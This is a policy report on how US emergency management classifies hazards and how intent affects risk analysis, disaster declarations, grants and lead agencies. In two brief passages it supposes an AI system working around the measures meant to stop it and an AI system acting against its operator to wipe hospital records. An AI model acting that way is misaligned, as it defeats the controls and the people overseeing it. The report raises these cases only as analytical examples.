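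"Unintentional" needs some interpretation, since people who cross a border usually do so on purpose. Presumably they don't intend to overwhelm the shelters and clinics on the other side. On that reading, an event can belong to the technological category even if every step was deliberate, as long as nobody was trying to cause the harm. The reading would also cover a dam operator who floods 40 farms to save the dam, a case that FEMA's definitions leave without a category.

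The footnote explains one awkward entry, migration, but it also describes the class to which the whole label refers. That description is consistent with the Lexicon, which counts negligence and error as accidental hazards whether or not a device was involved. As evidence, the footnote has limits. Officials under pressure to include migration may have put it wherever it looked least out of place, and the choice of category affected no calculation because the team studied migration only qualitatively. The team also applied the rule inconsistently, since the 2015 list still has the "unintentional introduction" of foot-and-mouth disease under natural hazards.

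### Blackouts and city fires

The 2015 assessment lists electric grid failures in a separate table of cross-cutting hazards rather than with the technological hazards. The same table includes urban fires that overwhelm normal firefighting. A cross-cutting hazard can occur on its own or as an effect of another event. For example, a grid can fail because a transformer burns out or because a hurricane knocks down the lines.

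The SNRA used a separate table because its main method requires entries that don't overlap. Otherwise, the analysts would count some losses twice. Suppose a hurricane kills 30 people, 12 of them because hospitals and homes lost power. If the main table included both hurricanes and blackouts, those 12 deaths would appear in both rows, and the rows would add up to 42 deaths.

Analysts can sometimes remove an overlap between hazards. The SNRA team took hurricanes out of its flood data so that it wouldn't count a hurricane's flooding as a separate flood. But the team concluded that it couldn't include blackouts and city fires in the numerical comparison, because too many other events on the list could cause them. Analysts could still study such hazards, provided that readers understood the overlap and nobody added the losses together.

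The team treated deliberate damage to the grid differently. A physical attack by a "hostile non-state actor(s)" that cuts power to a metropolitan area for at least three hours has its own entry in the main table, under adversarial events. The cross-cutting entry combines failures with natural and accidental causes but excludes deliberate ones. Two blackouts of the same length in the same city could therefore belong in different tables, depending on whether someone meant to cause them.

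The 2011 team had separated accidents from attacks in the same way. When it asked intelligence experts how often cyberattacks might have physical effects, it told them to consider dam failures, chemical releases, grid failures, nuclear reactor releases and transportation failures. Three of these have their own entries in the technological category. If a hacker opened a dam's gates and drowned people downstream, the deaths would count under cyberattacks, not dam failures.

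### Computer failures that nobody intended

Neither assessment could put cyberattacks on the same numerical scale as hazards such as floods. In 2011 the experts estimated how often serious cyberattacks would happen, but the team couldn't obtain agreed estimates of the damage, so it left both cyberattack entries out of the numerical comparison. In 2015 the team combined them into one entry and formally moved it to the list of events that it studied only qualitatively. The new entry has no dollar or casualty threshold. It covers attacks that cause "substantial harm to persons or critical infrastructure", significant data breaches or the erosion of national security.

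A less visible gap was computer failures without an attacker. The 2011 team considered cyber events caused intentionally, whether by a foreign government, a criminal or a malicious employee, but not accidental breaches or equipment malfunctions. None of the four technological entries covered these either. A software error that wiped out hospital records across the country would have met the Lexicon's definition of an accidental hazard, but would not have fitted any entry on the list.

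*Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* uses the "Flash Crash" of May 2010 to show how much damage a cyber event could do. Complex automated trades wiped about $1 trillion off US stocks within minutes, and some shares lost more than 90 percent of their value before prices recovered. The document acknowledges that nobody intended the crash, so the analysts were illustrating the damage an attack could do with an event that their own rules excluded. They may have had no better public example of that size, but they used an accident as evidence about attackers and left accidents of the same kind unexamined.

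The 2015 revision closed only a small part of this gap. It added an entry for accidental blackouts, which a software fault could cause. But the cyber entry covered only attacks, and none of the new technological entries covered lost data, failed software or automated trading. The team did suggest that later editions consider interruptions to telecommunications, gas and water. The definitions in both years allowed computer failures to be included, but the analysts used "cyber" to mean attacks and did not go back to cover other computer failures.

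### Georgia's version of the list

States can define the technological category differently from the SNRA. Georgia's emergency management agency, GEMA, uses the same three headings, but its *Hazard Identification and Grouping* lists only two technological hazards: dam failure and infrastructure failure, which covers communications, transportation, energy and public works.

Of the four events the SNRA originally classed as technological, only dam failure is clearly in the same category on Georgia's list. Georgia puts hazardous material releases, expressly including spills and leaks, under human-caused hazards. It also puts radiological releases there, both "technical" and "hostile", and the technical kind presumably includes a reactor accident. It lists foodborne disease as a natural hazard.

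| Event | SNRA | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Dam failure | Technological | Technological |
| Accidental chemical release | Technological | Human-caused |
| Reactor accident | Technological | Human-caused, as a "technical" release |
| Foodborne disease | Technological, if accidental | Natural |

GEMA doesn't define its headings, so any account of its reasoning is a guess. It may reserve "technological" for structures and networks that stop working, and use "human-caused" for harm that arises when people handle dangerous materials. It may also group hazards by the teams that respond to them, since a hazardous materials team is needed whether a tank leaked or someone blew it up. Either approach is reasonable for a state that has to organize its responders. The human-caused heading covers both leaking tanks and sniper attacks, so neither approach sorts hazards by intent.

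If Alder County were in Georgia, its chlorine release would be classed as human-caused even if the valve had simply corroded. This difference from the SNRA makes totals hard to compare. A researcher who compared the total of "human-caused" incidents from several states with the SNRA's would be mixing figures that include ordinary spills with figures that cover only attacks. One state's list isn't enough to establish how common this problem is, but it shows that readers can't tell from a category's name what it includes.

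### Intent matters more than technology

Whether a hazard involves technology does not reliably predict whether the federal lists classify it as technological. Space weather is listed as a natural hazard, although it does nearly all its damage through power lines, satellites and navigation equipment. Nuclear terrorism requires some of the most sophisticated technology on the list but is classified as adversarial. The technological category does include migrant surges, which need no technology, and *Salmonella* outbreaks, which can begin with unwashed hands. Severity does not define the category either, since it includes both a chemical leak that kills one person and a reactor accident that might kill 2,200.

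In all of the SNRA's technological entries, nobody intends the harm. Lack of intent is part of the Lexicon's definition of accidental hazards, and the 2015 footnote applies it to the whole technological category. The SNRA also lists accidental blackouts separately from attacks on the grid. Because floods and earthquakes lack intent too, the category needs a second condition, which is that people contributed to the event by building something that failed, making a mistake or, in the case of migration, acting for reasons of their own. The SNRA applied this second condition loosely, as foot-and-mouth disease shows. It was much stricter about intent, and none of the ten technological entries in 2015 has an attacker.

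To classify a new hazard under the federal scheme, an analyst has to find out whether anyone meant to do harm, because knowing that the hazard involves a computer or a reactor helps very little.

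## What makes a threat adversarial

To decide whether anyone meant to do harm, an analyst needs to know who can have intentions and what they have to intend. The 2010 DHS Risk Lexicon defines adversary, intent, intentional hazard and threat, but the definitions are not fully consistent, and only some mention people.

### Adversaries and intent

The Lexicon defines an adversary as an individual, group, organization or government that "conducts or has the intent to conduct detrimental activities." All four are people or made up of people, and the example given is al-Qaeda. An adversary doesn't need the means to succeed, so a cell that intends to release sarin but can't make any still counts.

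The DHS definition of an adversary is probably wider than DHS wanted, because conducting a detrimental activity is enough to qualify, with or without intent to harm. Most of the related entries are about attacks, which suggests that DHS meant deliberate harm. But on a literal reading, a company that dumps solvent into a river is an adversary even if nobody there thought about the river.

DHS defines intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective." The 2008 edition defined it as "determination to achieve an objective", and DHS gave no reason for the change. The older wording was easier to apply because observers can see determination in what people do, such as trying again after a first attempt fails. Analysts can't observe a state of mind directly, so they have to infer it from evidence such as the content of extremist websites, an example DHS gives.

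DHS adds that in estimates of terrorism, an adversary's intent often refers to the likelihood that the adversary will attempt a particular type of attack. In this sense, intent is a probability, and an analyst can estimate it without determining what the adversary was thinking.

The DHS Lexicon defines an intentional hazard as a source of harm created by "a deliberate action or a planned course of action." The definition doesn't specify who acts, and it requires only the action to be deliberate, not the harm. If the dam operator above Alder County opens the spillway to save the dam and ruins 40 farms, that counts as an intentional hazard, even though the operator is not an adversary. DHS's example is a cyberattack, so the department may not have considered such cases.

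### Threats and hazards

DHS defines a threat about as broadly as FEMA does, as any natural or man-made occurrence, individual, entity or action with the potential to do harm. But DHS narrows the word in notes to two other entries. It explains under "hazard" that a threat is directed at something, such as a building or a network, while a hazard is not, and under "adversary" that a threat has both intent and capability. A hurricane fits the definition, but the notes exclude it because it has no intent and isn't directed at anything.

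The inconsistency may have arisen because DHS wrote the Lexicon by merging definitions that different offices already used. DHS analysts can avoid the problem in calculations, where "threat" means a likelihood. For an attack, this is the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, given the adversary's intent and capability, and for anything else it is the likelihood that the hazard occurs.

The idea of direction is still useful because it distinguishes between chlorine that leaks through a corroded valve and chlorine that somebody releases when the wind will carry it toward a target.

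### Risks that react to defenses

The 2010 edition introduced two terms that relate more directly to the three categories. Adaptive risk "includes threats intentionally caused by humans", such as terrorism, civil disturbances, transnational crime and harm by insiders. Non-adaptive risk "includes threats caused by natural and technological hazards", such as a tornado. DHS thus treated technological hazards, as a group, as things that don't react.

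The two definitions sort risks by cause, but the reason given in the notes beneath them is about behavior. The people behind an adaptive risk can change what they do in response to protective measures, while non-adaptive risks come from physical characteristics that do not change in response. A levee may push water onto the opposite bank, but an engineer can calculate that in advance because the river is not trying to get past the levee.

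Being human and reacting to defenses are different properties. Some natural hazards react to countermeasures, though without any planning, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Terrorists and smugglers have both properties, so DHS had little practical reason to separate them in 2010. An AI system that worked around the measures meant to stop it would be reacting to defenses without being human. Both definitions use the word "includes", which leaves some room for cases they don't name.

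DHS calls the reaction itself threat shifting, and describes four ways in which adversaries can respond to an obstacle:

- They can wait, for example to watch the site for longer.
- They can choose a less protected target.
- They can commit more people or money.
- They can change the weapon, the route or another part of the plan.

Shifting can take an adversary very little effort. When police occupy one street corner, drug dealers move a few blocks away. In other cases, shifting takes time and money, exposes the plan to more surveillance or leads to a less damaging attack, so the defense helps even though it doesn't prevent the attempt. DHS also warns that a defense can lead the adversary to choose an attack that is more likely to succeed or does more damage.

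Adversaries may change their plans even when nobody has identified them. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshees, a religious community in a dispute with its Oregon county, put *Salmonella* on the salad bars of eight restaurants. They infected 751 people, 45 of whom went to the hospital. This was a test for a plan to poison the county's water on Election Day and keep voters at home. Federal investigators didn't recognize the outbreak as deliberate until about a year later, when the commune collapsed. Until then, it looked like accidental food contamination, which the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (SNRA) counts as a technological hazard. Even so, the federal investigations may have deterred the group from the larger attack, according to a July 2015 working draft of the SNRA.

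### Two sites and one attacker

An adversary's reaction changes how much a protective measure reduces expected loss. Suppose two industrial sites each have 0.1 accidents a year, and each accident costs $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year per site, or $20 million in all. If the owner halves the accident rate at one site, the loss there falls to $5 million and the total to $15 million.

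An attacker who strikes 0.2 times a year, always at the weaker site, and does $100 million of damage each time causes the same expected loss as the accidents, $20 million a year. If the owner hardens one site, the attacker goes to the other, so the spending doesn't reduce the expected loss. However, an analyst who looked only at the hardened site would see attacks there stop altogether.

The result depends on how easily the attacker can move:

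| Source of harm | Expected yearly loss before hardening one site | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | $20 million | $15 million |
| An attacker who switches sites at no cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| An attacker who switches, but needs longer to prepare and strikes 0.15 times a year | $20 million | $15 million |
| An attacker who switches to a site where an attack does $150 million of damage | $20 million | $30 million |

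The attacker who needs longer to prepare leaves the owner as well off as in the accident case, so hardening can help even against an intelligent opponent. But the owner can't tell from the sites alone which row applies, because that depends on the attacker's other options. A record of past attacks shows only what the attacker did when the defenses were different.

Analysts sometimes estimate "unmitigated" risk by imagining a site with no protection. DHS considers this reasonable for natural hazards but a poor approximation for crime and terrorism, because it doesn't account for how many more people would try to get into an unprotected site.

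### A method built for machines

The dispute over how to estimate such risks centers on probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed for complex systems such as nuclear reactors. An analyst breaks an accident into steps, assigns each a probability and combines them. In the Lexicon's example of an unnamed system, there is a 5 percent chance of an attempted attack, a 10 percent chance that the guards fail to stop it and a 30 percent chance that the security equipment also fails. Multiplying these gives a 0.15 percent chance of a successful attack. Including a 20 percent chance of a natural disaster brings the total chance of damage to about 20.1 percent.

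If the owner buys better equipment that fails only 3 percent of the time, the calculated chance of a successful attack falls by a factor of ten, to 0.015 percent. But this assumes the 5 percent stays the same. An attacker who notices the new equipment may go elsewhere or find another way in. The example also treats failures by the guards and the equipment as independent, which is more realistic for random breakdowns than for an intruder who waits until both are weak. DHS notes that when people choose whether to cause an event, its probability may depend on its consequences, since terrorists may prefer a target because an attack there would kill more people.

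DHS used probabilistic methods to assess terrorism risk. In *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009) noted that analysts had relied on these methods for more than 30 years in fields such as industrial safety and medicine, but acknowledged that applying them to terrorism was new and controversial. They were responding to a December 2008 commentary by Gregory Parnell and colleagues. Also in 2008, the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, reviewed DHS's bioterrorism assessment and subtitled its review "a call for change". In 2015, the SNRA team still considered it the most comprehensive and critical review of the approach.

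A second review, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), covered the whole department and found that only its analysis of natural disasters was good enough to support decisions. The validity and reliability of the department's other methods were untested. DHS therefore couldn't show that its terrorism estimates were right, although they may have been.

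The National Research Council recommended that DHS keep treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, while appreciating how complex each of these is for terrorism, and build up its expertise in social science. "A function of" is a looser requirement than "the product of" and allows threat to depend on vulnerability, as it does when an attacker looks for the weaker site.

### Can analysts put a probability on a terrorist's choice?

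Barry Ezell and four colleagues made the strongest defense of the product formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). The formula calculates expected losses by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. They argued that expected losses are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They reasoned that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and natural or engineered systems.

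The argument for estimating the probability of attacks has some merit. A meteorologist and an intelligence analyst both work from incomplete information, and both can express a degree of belief as a number. Officials also have to divide budgets between floods and bombings, whether or not anyone estimates the chance of a bombing.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the comparison fails because attackers gather information too, sometimes including the defender's own estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which may be too hard. The attacker chooses the third, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker learned it, however good the experts were. A different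 attacker might have no idea what would work and copy the option that the defender rates most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then prove correct, even a random one.

Secrecy would prevent both problems, but Brown and Cox give another example in which the attacker never sees the estimates. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. A conventional analyst would predict that the attacker will choose plan B, because it is more likely to work, and would recommend preparing heavily against it.

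That is the right answer only if the attacker can't find out more before choosing. If the attacker can test whether plan B will work, there is a 40 percent chance that the test fails and the attacker turns to plan A, for which the defender hasn't prepared. The expected deaths under their assumptions are:

| What the attacker can learn first | Prepare heavily against B | Prepare lightly against both |
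|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change the choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that the attacker picks A if both would work. The defender's knowledge is the same in every row. The best defense depends on what the attacker can discover, which the defender may have no way of knowing.

Brown and Cox therefore recommend robust decisions, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad across all the situations the defender considers possible. In this example, that option is light preparation against both plans, since it never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths. If the attacker turns out to be unable to learn anything, however, it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than another option would.

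The example doesn't support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans fully. They reason that the attacker may find that neither plan works and give up. Full research does lower the chance of an attack from 100 to 72 percent, but all of those attacks succeed. An attacker who can't do any research succeeds only 60 percent of the time, so better-informed attackers kill more people in this example.

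Past attacks can also mislead the defender. Brown and Cox invent a record in which elite and ordinary attackers have used two types of attack:

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed more often with type B, but type A has the higher overall rate only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A defender who sees only the bottom row would conclude that type A is about four times as likely to succeed, and would spend the money on defending against it. If the new defenses push attackers toward type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

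### The reply, and what it left open

Ezell objected that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, that toy examples don't show the alternatives would work at full scale, and that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations his own paper already admitted. This report takes his objections from Brown and Cox's response, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge that only the terrorists have, and that a single counterexample can disprove a general claim.

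Both answers are logically correct, but they don't establish how often the formula leads to bad decisions in practice. That depends on how much real terrorists know that analysts don't, which invented numbers can't show. Robust analysis is also harder than Brown and Cox suggest. The defender still has to list what the attacker might know, and a list that omits the attacker's actual plan can also give false confidence.

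They also disagreed about the experts. Brown and Cox cited Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting to argue that experts' probabilities for the actions of foreign leaders and combatants tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a crisis-warning system, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, that had a target of 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox replied with a published evaluation of that system, which found that a crude model could come close to the target by predicting roughly that places already in conflict would stay in conflict, and that such a model misses every new outbreak. This is a good reason to distrust headline accuracy figures, but it is weaker evidence about the forecasts of an analyst who has secret reports on one particular group.

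Other researchers wanted to model the attacker's choice directly. *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis*, a contents list from the security trade magazine GIT Sicherheit, includes John Hall's *The Elephant in the Room Is Called Game Theory* and a bioterrorism model that Parnell and two colleagues called "intelligent adversary risk analysis". DHS defines game theory as modeling "agents" whose success depends on one another's choices, and its definition doesn't require the agents to be human.

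Suppose a city can guard only one of two sites each day. An attack does $100 million of damage at the first site or $300 million at the second, unless guards are there to stop it. If the city always guards the second site, the attacker hits the first and does $100 million of damage. If the city guards the second site on three days out of four, chosen at random, and the first site on the other days, an attack on either does $75 million of damage on average, and the attacker gains nothing by studying the schedule. Estimating which site is more likely to be attacked wouldn't produce this plan. The calculation assumes that the attacker wants to maximize damage as the city measures it, and a group that wanted a symbolic target would behave differently.

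DHS also lists a more modest technique, break-even analysis, which calculates how often an attack would have to occur for a security measure to be worth its cost. If a barrier costs $2 million a year and would prevent a $100 million loss, it pays for itself when the attack would otherwise happen more than once every 50 years. Officials then only have to judge whether the real frequency is above or below that figure. This avoids false precision but doesn't solve the problem of threat shifting, because the barrier prevents no loss if the attacker chooses a neighboring target instead.

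### How the SNRA estimated attacks

The SNRA team mostly sided with Ezell and his colleagues, at least in its choice of data. For five of the ten human-caused events it assessed in 2011 (nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical attacks, and the poisoning of food), it took likelihoods from DHS's 2011 Integrated Terrorism Risk Assessment, which uses probabilistic risk assessment. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* calls that method complex and mature, and refers readers to Ezell's 2010 paper for details.

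For biological, chemical and radiological attacks, the team counted only those that succeeded, leaving out plots that the authorities stopped and devices that failed. The resulting frequency depends on both how often terrorists try and how often they succeed. If it falls by half, the defenses may be stopping more attacks or terrorists may have switched to another kind of attack, and the frequency alone doesn't show which.

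The analysts examined the consequences of a nuclear attack in much more detail. They considered nine cities and four sizes of bomb, and calculated the effects at 12 times of the year to allow for different weather. If they gave the dates equal weight, they treated the weather as a matter of chance, as it would be for a reactor accident, even though a terrorist with a working bomb could wait for a wind that suited the attack.

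The intelligence experts' figures for cyberattacks came from expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' judgments into numbers, often with a low, a best and a high estimate. DHS calls the result a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief based on the available evidence. An expert might give an attack a 10 percent chance of happening in the next five years, which works out to an average of about one attack every 48 years. Elicitation can supply a figure even when there are no past events to count. The frequencies of the remaining attacks, such as armed assaults and bombings, probably also depended on experts, but the public summary lists expert judgment only as a general source.

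An expert can take past adaptation into account. Someone who knows that airlines have locked cockpit doors will presumably lower the estimate for hijacked aircraft and perhaps raise it for truck bombs. But each estimate is a single figure based on the defenses in place at the time. Officials can't learn from it how the figure would change if they built a new defense, which they need to know before building it.

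The Department of Homeland Security acknowledged in its summary of the SNRA that terrorists' "evolving tactics in response to changes in defensive posture are not included." The omission did limited damage to the comparison of hazards, because the SNRA team was only trying to be accurate within a factor of ten. In the two-site example, the attacker's reaction makes the difference between $15 million and $20 million, which is too small to show at that precision. But that $5 million is the entire benefit of hardening the site. The department also expected officials to use the SNRA when they discussed which capabilities to invest in, and whether such an investment did any good could depend on how attackers reacted to it.

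## What the category changes in funding, planning and response

FEMA's three categories have little legal force by themselves. A hazard's cause matters when a statute, grant rule or presidential directive attaches consequences to it. Most of these rules use other terms, such as "natural catastrophe" or "terrorism", that only partly match FEMA's categories. A planner could therefore move a hazard from the technological list to the human-caused list without changing anyone's budget, but a detail such as whether a tank exploded could decide whether the President may declare a major disaster.

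### Fires, floods and explosions

Many federal relief programs become available when the President declares a major disaster under the Stafford Act. In almost all cases, a governor has to request the declaration first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023).

The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* covers any natural catastrophe and, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". In both cases, the President must also find that the damage is severe enough to warrant the aid.

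Suppose a tank car explodes in Alder County's rail yard. The event fits the definition whether a valve was faulty or somebody planted a bomb. If the car only leaks, and the chlorine poisons the same number of people, the event doesn't fit, even if the leak was sabotage, because a leak is neither natural nor a fire, flood or explosion. The distinction between technological and human-caused hazards makes no difference in either case.

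A purely digital event fails the test for the same reason. If software wiped the patient records of every hospital in a state, the event wouldn't be a major disaster under the Act, whether the cause was a criminal, a faulty update or an AI system acting against its operator. If the software opened a dam's gates instead, the result would be a flood, and the cause wouldn't matter. A similar case occurred in Missouri in December 2005, when the pumps at the Taum Sauk reservoir kept running after its water-level sensors had come loose, and the reservoir overflowed and gave way. *Networking Emergency Response*, a law journal article that argues for modernizing FEMA and the Stafford Act, includes the failure among its examples.

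The definition of a major disaster was wider in 1974, when Congress ended its list of disasters with "or other catastrophe". Congress used the same words for emergencies, the Act's lesser type of declaration. President Carter declared emergencies over the chemical waste at Love Canal, New York, in 1978 and over the arrival of Cuban refugees in the Mariel boatlift in 1980. An official of Congress's audit agency told a Senate hearing that these decisions had caused considerable controversy over whether the law covered catastrophes that weren't natural, and the agency asked Congress to clarify it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), Congress removed "other catastrophe" from both definitions in 1988, which narrowed major disasters but left emergencies broad.

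An emergency is now "any occasion or instance" for which the President decides that states and localities need federal help to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe. The hospital records case could qualify. The President can sometimes act without a governor's request, as Trump did when he declared a nationwide emergency over COVID-19 in 2020.

Aid for an emergency is more limited than for a major disaster, according to FEMA's training page *Stafford Act*. The Act sets a limit of $5 million per emergency, which the President can exceed if the need continues, with a report to Congress. An emergency declaration only provides assistance and doesn't empower FEMA to order a company to shut down a computer system.

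### What presidents have approved

The definitions explain some past decisions better than others:

| Event | Type of declaration | President's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Love Canal chemical waste, 1978 | Emergency | Approved |
| Heat wave in Missouri, 1980 | Major disaster | Denied |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Emergency | Denied |
| Unrest in Los Angeles, 1992 | Major disaster | Approved |
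| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | Emergency, then major disaster | Approved |
| Crash of TWA Flight 800, 1996 | Major disaster | Denied |
| COVID-19 pandemic, 2020 | Emergency, then major disaster | Approved |
| Chemical train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, 2023 | Major disaster | Denied |

The 1980 heat wave, which together with a drought killed more than a thousand people across much of the country, and the explosion of Flight 800 both seem to fit the definition in force at the time, the first because it was natural and the second because it was an explosion. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground four months after Congress had broadened the wording for emergencies, yet the mayor of Valdez told a House subcommittee that his town got no declaration because the spill wasn't a natural disaster. The statute didn't require an emergency to be natural. Either the officials he dealt with were applying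 an older idea of a disaster, or the President had other reasons.

The cost threshold explains part of the pattern. FEMA bases its advice to the President mainly on the damage to public infrastructure relative to the state's population, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism*. An attack that killed many people but left roads and public buildings standing could therefore fall short, and one with no fire or explosion, such as a release of nerve gas, could fail to meet the definition. Webster, in *Stafford Act and Selected Federal Recovery Programs for Civil Unrest*, found both obstacles in the requests that followed the one approved in 1992. The definition doesn't mention protest or unrest, and the damage generally didn't reach the cost threshold. Wiping the hospital records would probably not reach it either, because that wouldn't damage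 public infrastructure.

Some people want Congress to make all acts of terrorism eligible for major disaster aid. Opponents reply that states and localities should pay when damage is limited, whatever the cause, and that an emergency declaration is still available. Their first argument fits the rest of the Stafford Act, which focuses on how much an event costs. It is less persuasive when the costs fall mainly on people and private companies, because FEMA's measure of damage largely misses those costs.

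### Grants for terrorism

Intent matters much more for homeland security grants. The Homeland Security Act directs the main grants for states and high-risk cities toward terrorism. Recipients may buy things that also help in other disasters, as long as the purchase builds a capability they need to deal with terrorism. Raising houses out of the floodplain would not pass this test, but Alder County's second decontamination trailer could, because a crew would wash chlorine off people the same way after a bombing as after a derailment.

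Terrorism is narrower than FEMA's human-caused category. The Homeland Security Act defines it as a crime that endangers life or could destroy critical infrastructure, and that appears intended to intimidate or coerce the public or to influence the government. A ransomware gang that only wants money is an adversary in the DHS Risk Lexicon but probably not a terrorist group under the Act. Reclassifying a hazard from technological to human-caused therefore wouldn't by itself make it eligible for these grants. Describing equipment that serves two purposes would help more. Jurisdictions can also apply for Emergency Management Performance Grants, which cover all hazards.

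The National Preparedness Goal also limits its Prevention mission area to terrorism. If an inspector finds a crack in a dam and has the reservoir drained, the work falls under Protection or Mitigation, even if it prevents the dam from failing.

Usually this affects only the headings. State dam inspectors don't get their authority from the Goal. Prevention also shares most of its specialized capabilities, including intelligence sharing and the interception of threats, with Protection, which covers all hazards. The exception is "forensics and attribution", the work of establishing who was behind an attack. The Goal lists it only under Prevention, so a planner would find it only under terrorism, even though investigators would need much the same skills to work out which system had caused a large computer failure, and whose it was.

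### Mitigation plans and the National Risk Index

For hazard mitigation, the important distinction is between natural hazards and all other hazards. Federal regulations require a local mitigation plan to describe all the natural hazards that can affect the area, but FEMA can't reject a plan for leaving out a chlorine release or a cyberattack.

Adding a hazard to a risk assessment doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Barnosky and colleagues found that every jurisdiction they reviewed identified flooding and directed a significant share of its mitigation work at it, but some states listed or even prioritized other hazards without planning any action against them. States also influence which projects go forward for grants, so a county worried about its rail yard would need the state to share its concern.

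The National Risk Index also covers only natural hazards, so an emergency manager can use it to look up a county's hurricane risk but not its risk from chemical releases or software failures. GAO found that FEMA hadn't explained how to use the index alongside its other risk tools. Guidance would be particularly useful for hazards the index omits, because users could mistake a low score for low overall risk.

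### Who takes charge

The type of incident also affects which federal agency leads:

| Incident | Lead |
|---|---|
| Oil spill or chemical release | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inland, the Coast Guard on the coast |
| Terrorist attack | The FBI for the criminal investigation, DHS for coordinating federal help |
| Significant cyber incident | The FBI for investigating whoever is responsible, CISA for helping victims protect and restore their systems, the Director of National Intelligence's office for intelligence support |

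After most disasters, local officials direct the response and the federal government supports them, but for oil spills a separate national plan puts a federal coordinator in command. The two approaches conflicted in 2010, when an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling unit led to a spill of more than 200 million gallons of oil in the Gulf of Mexico. Governors and mayors who were used to directing hurricane responses had less authority over this one because it was an oil spill. Admiral Thad Allen, who commanded the response, said that trying to reconcile the two plans during a major disaster was "not a good business practice".

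President George W. Bush's Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 (HSPD-5), from 2003, is the legal basis for the Attorney General's lead role in criminal investigations of terrorist acts by individuals or groups. The rest of the directive depends much less on cause. The Secretary of Homeland Security must coordinate federal resources if another federal agency asks for help, overwhelmed state and local authorities ask for it, more than one federal agency becomes substantially involved, or the President orders it.

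Investigators often have to start before they know what kind of incident they are investigating. When TWA Flight 800 crashed off Long Island in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, the National Transportation Safety Board led the inquiry and worked with the FBI in case it was terrorism. The investigators eventually found that fuel vapor had exploded in a wing tank. Under current law, the Board must give the FBI priority if the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, concludes that an accident may have been an intentional crime. The FBI can therefore take the lead before anyone proves intent.

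A correct label doesn't guarantee an orderly response either. Nobody doubted that the anthrax letters of October 2001, which killed five people, were an attack. The plan for terrorism at the time put the FBI in charge of the crisis and FEMA in charge of its consequences. But a 2002 study quoted by the Congressional Research Service found that participants were generally unaware of how useful the federal plan could be. The Capitol Police managed the first days at the Senate without an incident command structure, and then hired a consultant to run the operation.

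An event also doesn't need a label before somebody can lead the response. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 44 (PPD-44), from 2016, covers incidents without a Stafford Act declaration. The President can name a lead agency, or the agencies involved can agree on one, and FEMA can lend that agency its staff and expertise. Being refused a declaration can cost a state a great deal of money, but FEMA can still help. In East Palestine, FEMA sent an incident management team and went door to door checking on families, although President Biden ultimately denied Ohio's request for a declaration.

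### Cyber incidents without an attacker

The federal definition of a significant cyber incident doesn't require malice. Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), issued in 2016, covers events on or through a computer network that jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or information. An event is significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health and safety. A faulty update that disabled thousands of hospital computers could meet this test without an attacker. The FBI, which investigates and pursues the people responsible, would then have little to do, while CISA's role would be the same.

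The main statutory definitions are narrower in one respect, because they cover only events that jeopardize computer systems or information "without lawful authority". Authority depends on permission rather than motive, so an employee who breaks into a payroll system out of curiosity acts without it even if they mean no harm. The faulty update is harder to classify. The hospitals let the vendor install software but never agreed to let it crash their machines, and lawyers could argue about which of those facts counts.

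This matters because Congress has created a separate declaration for these events. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant cyber incident and draw on a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. The fund can pay for malware analysis or replacement equipment, which the hospitals would need more than cots and bottled water. It fills part of the gap the Stafford Act leaves for digital events, but it doesn't provide the range of aid to households and local governments that can follow a major disaster.

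Federal officials have also prepared for a large computer failure, even though there was no attacker and no precedent. Before the year 2000, many programs stored years as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900. FEMA chaired the federal working group on emergency services, prepared for breakdowns in several places at once and helped write a special supplement to the national response plan. Officials had an unusual advantage because they knew the date the failures would begin.

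### Planning from impacts

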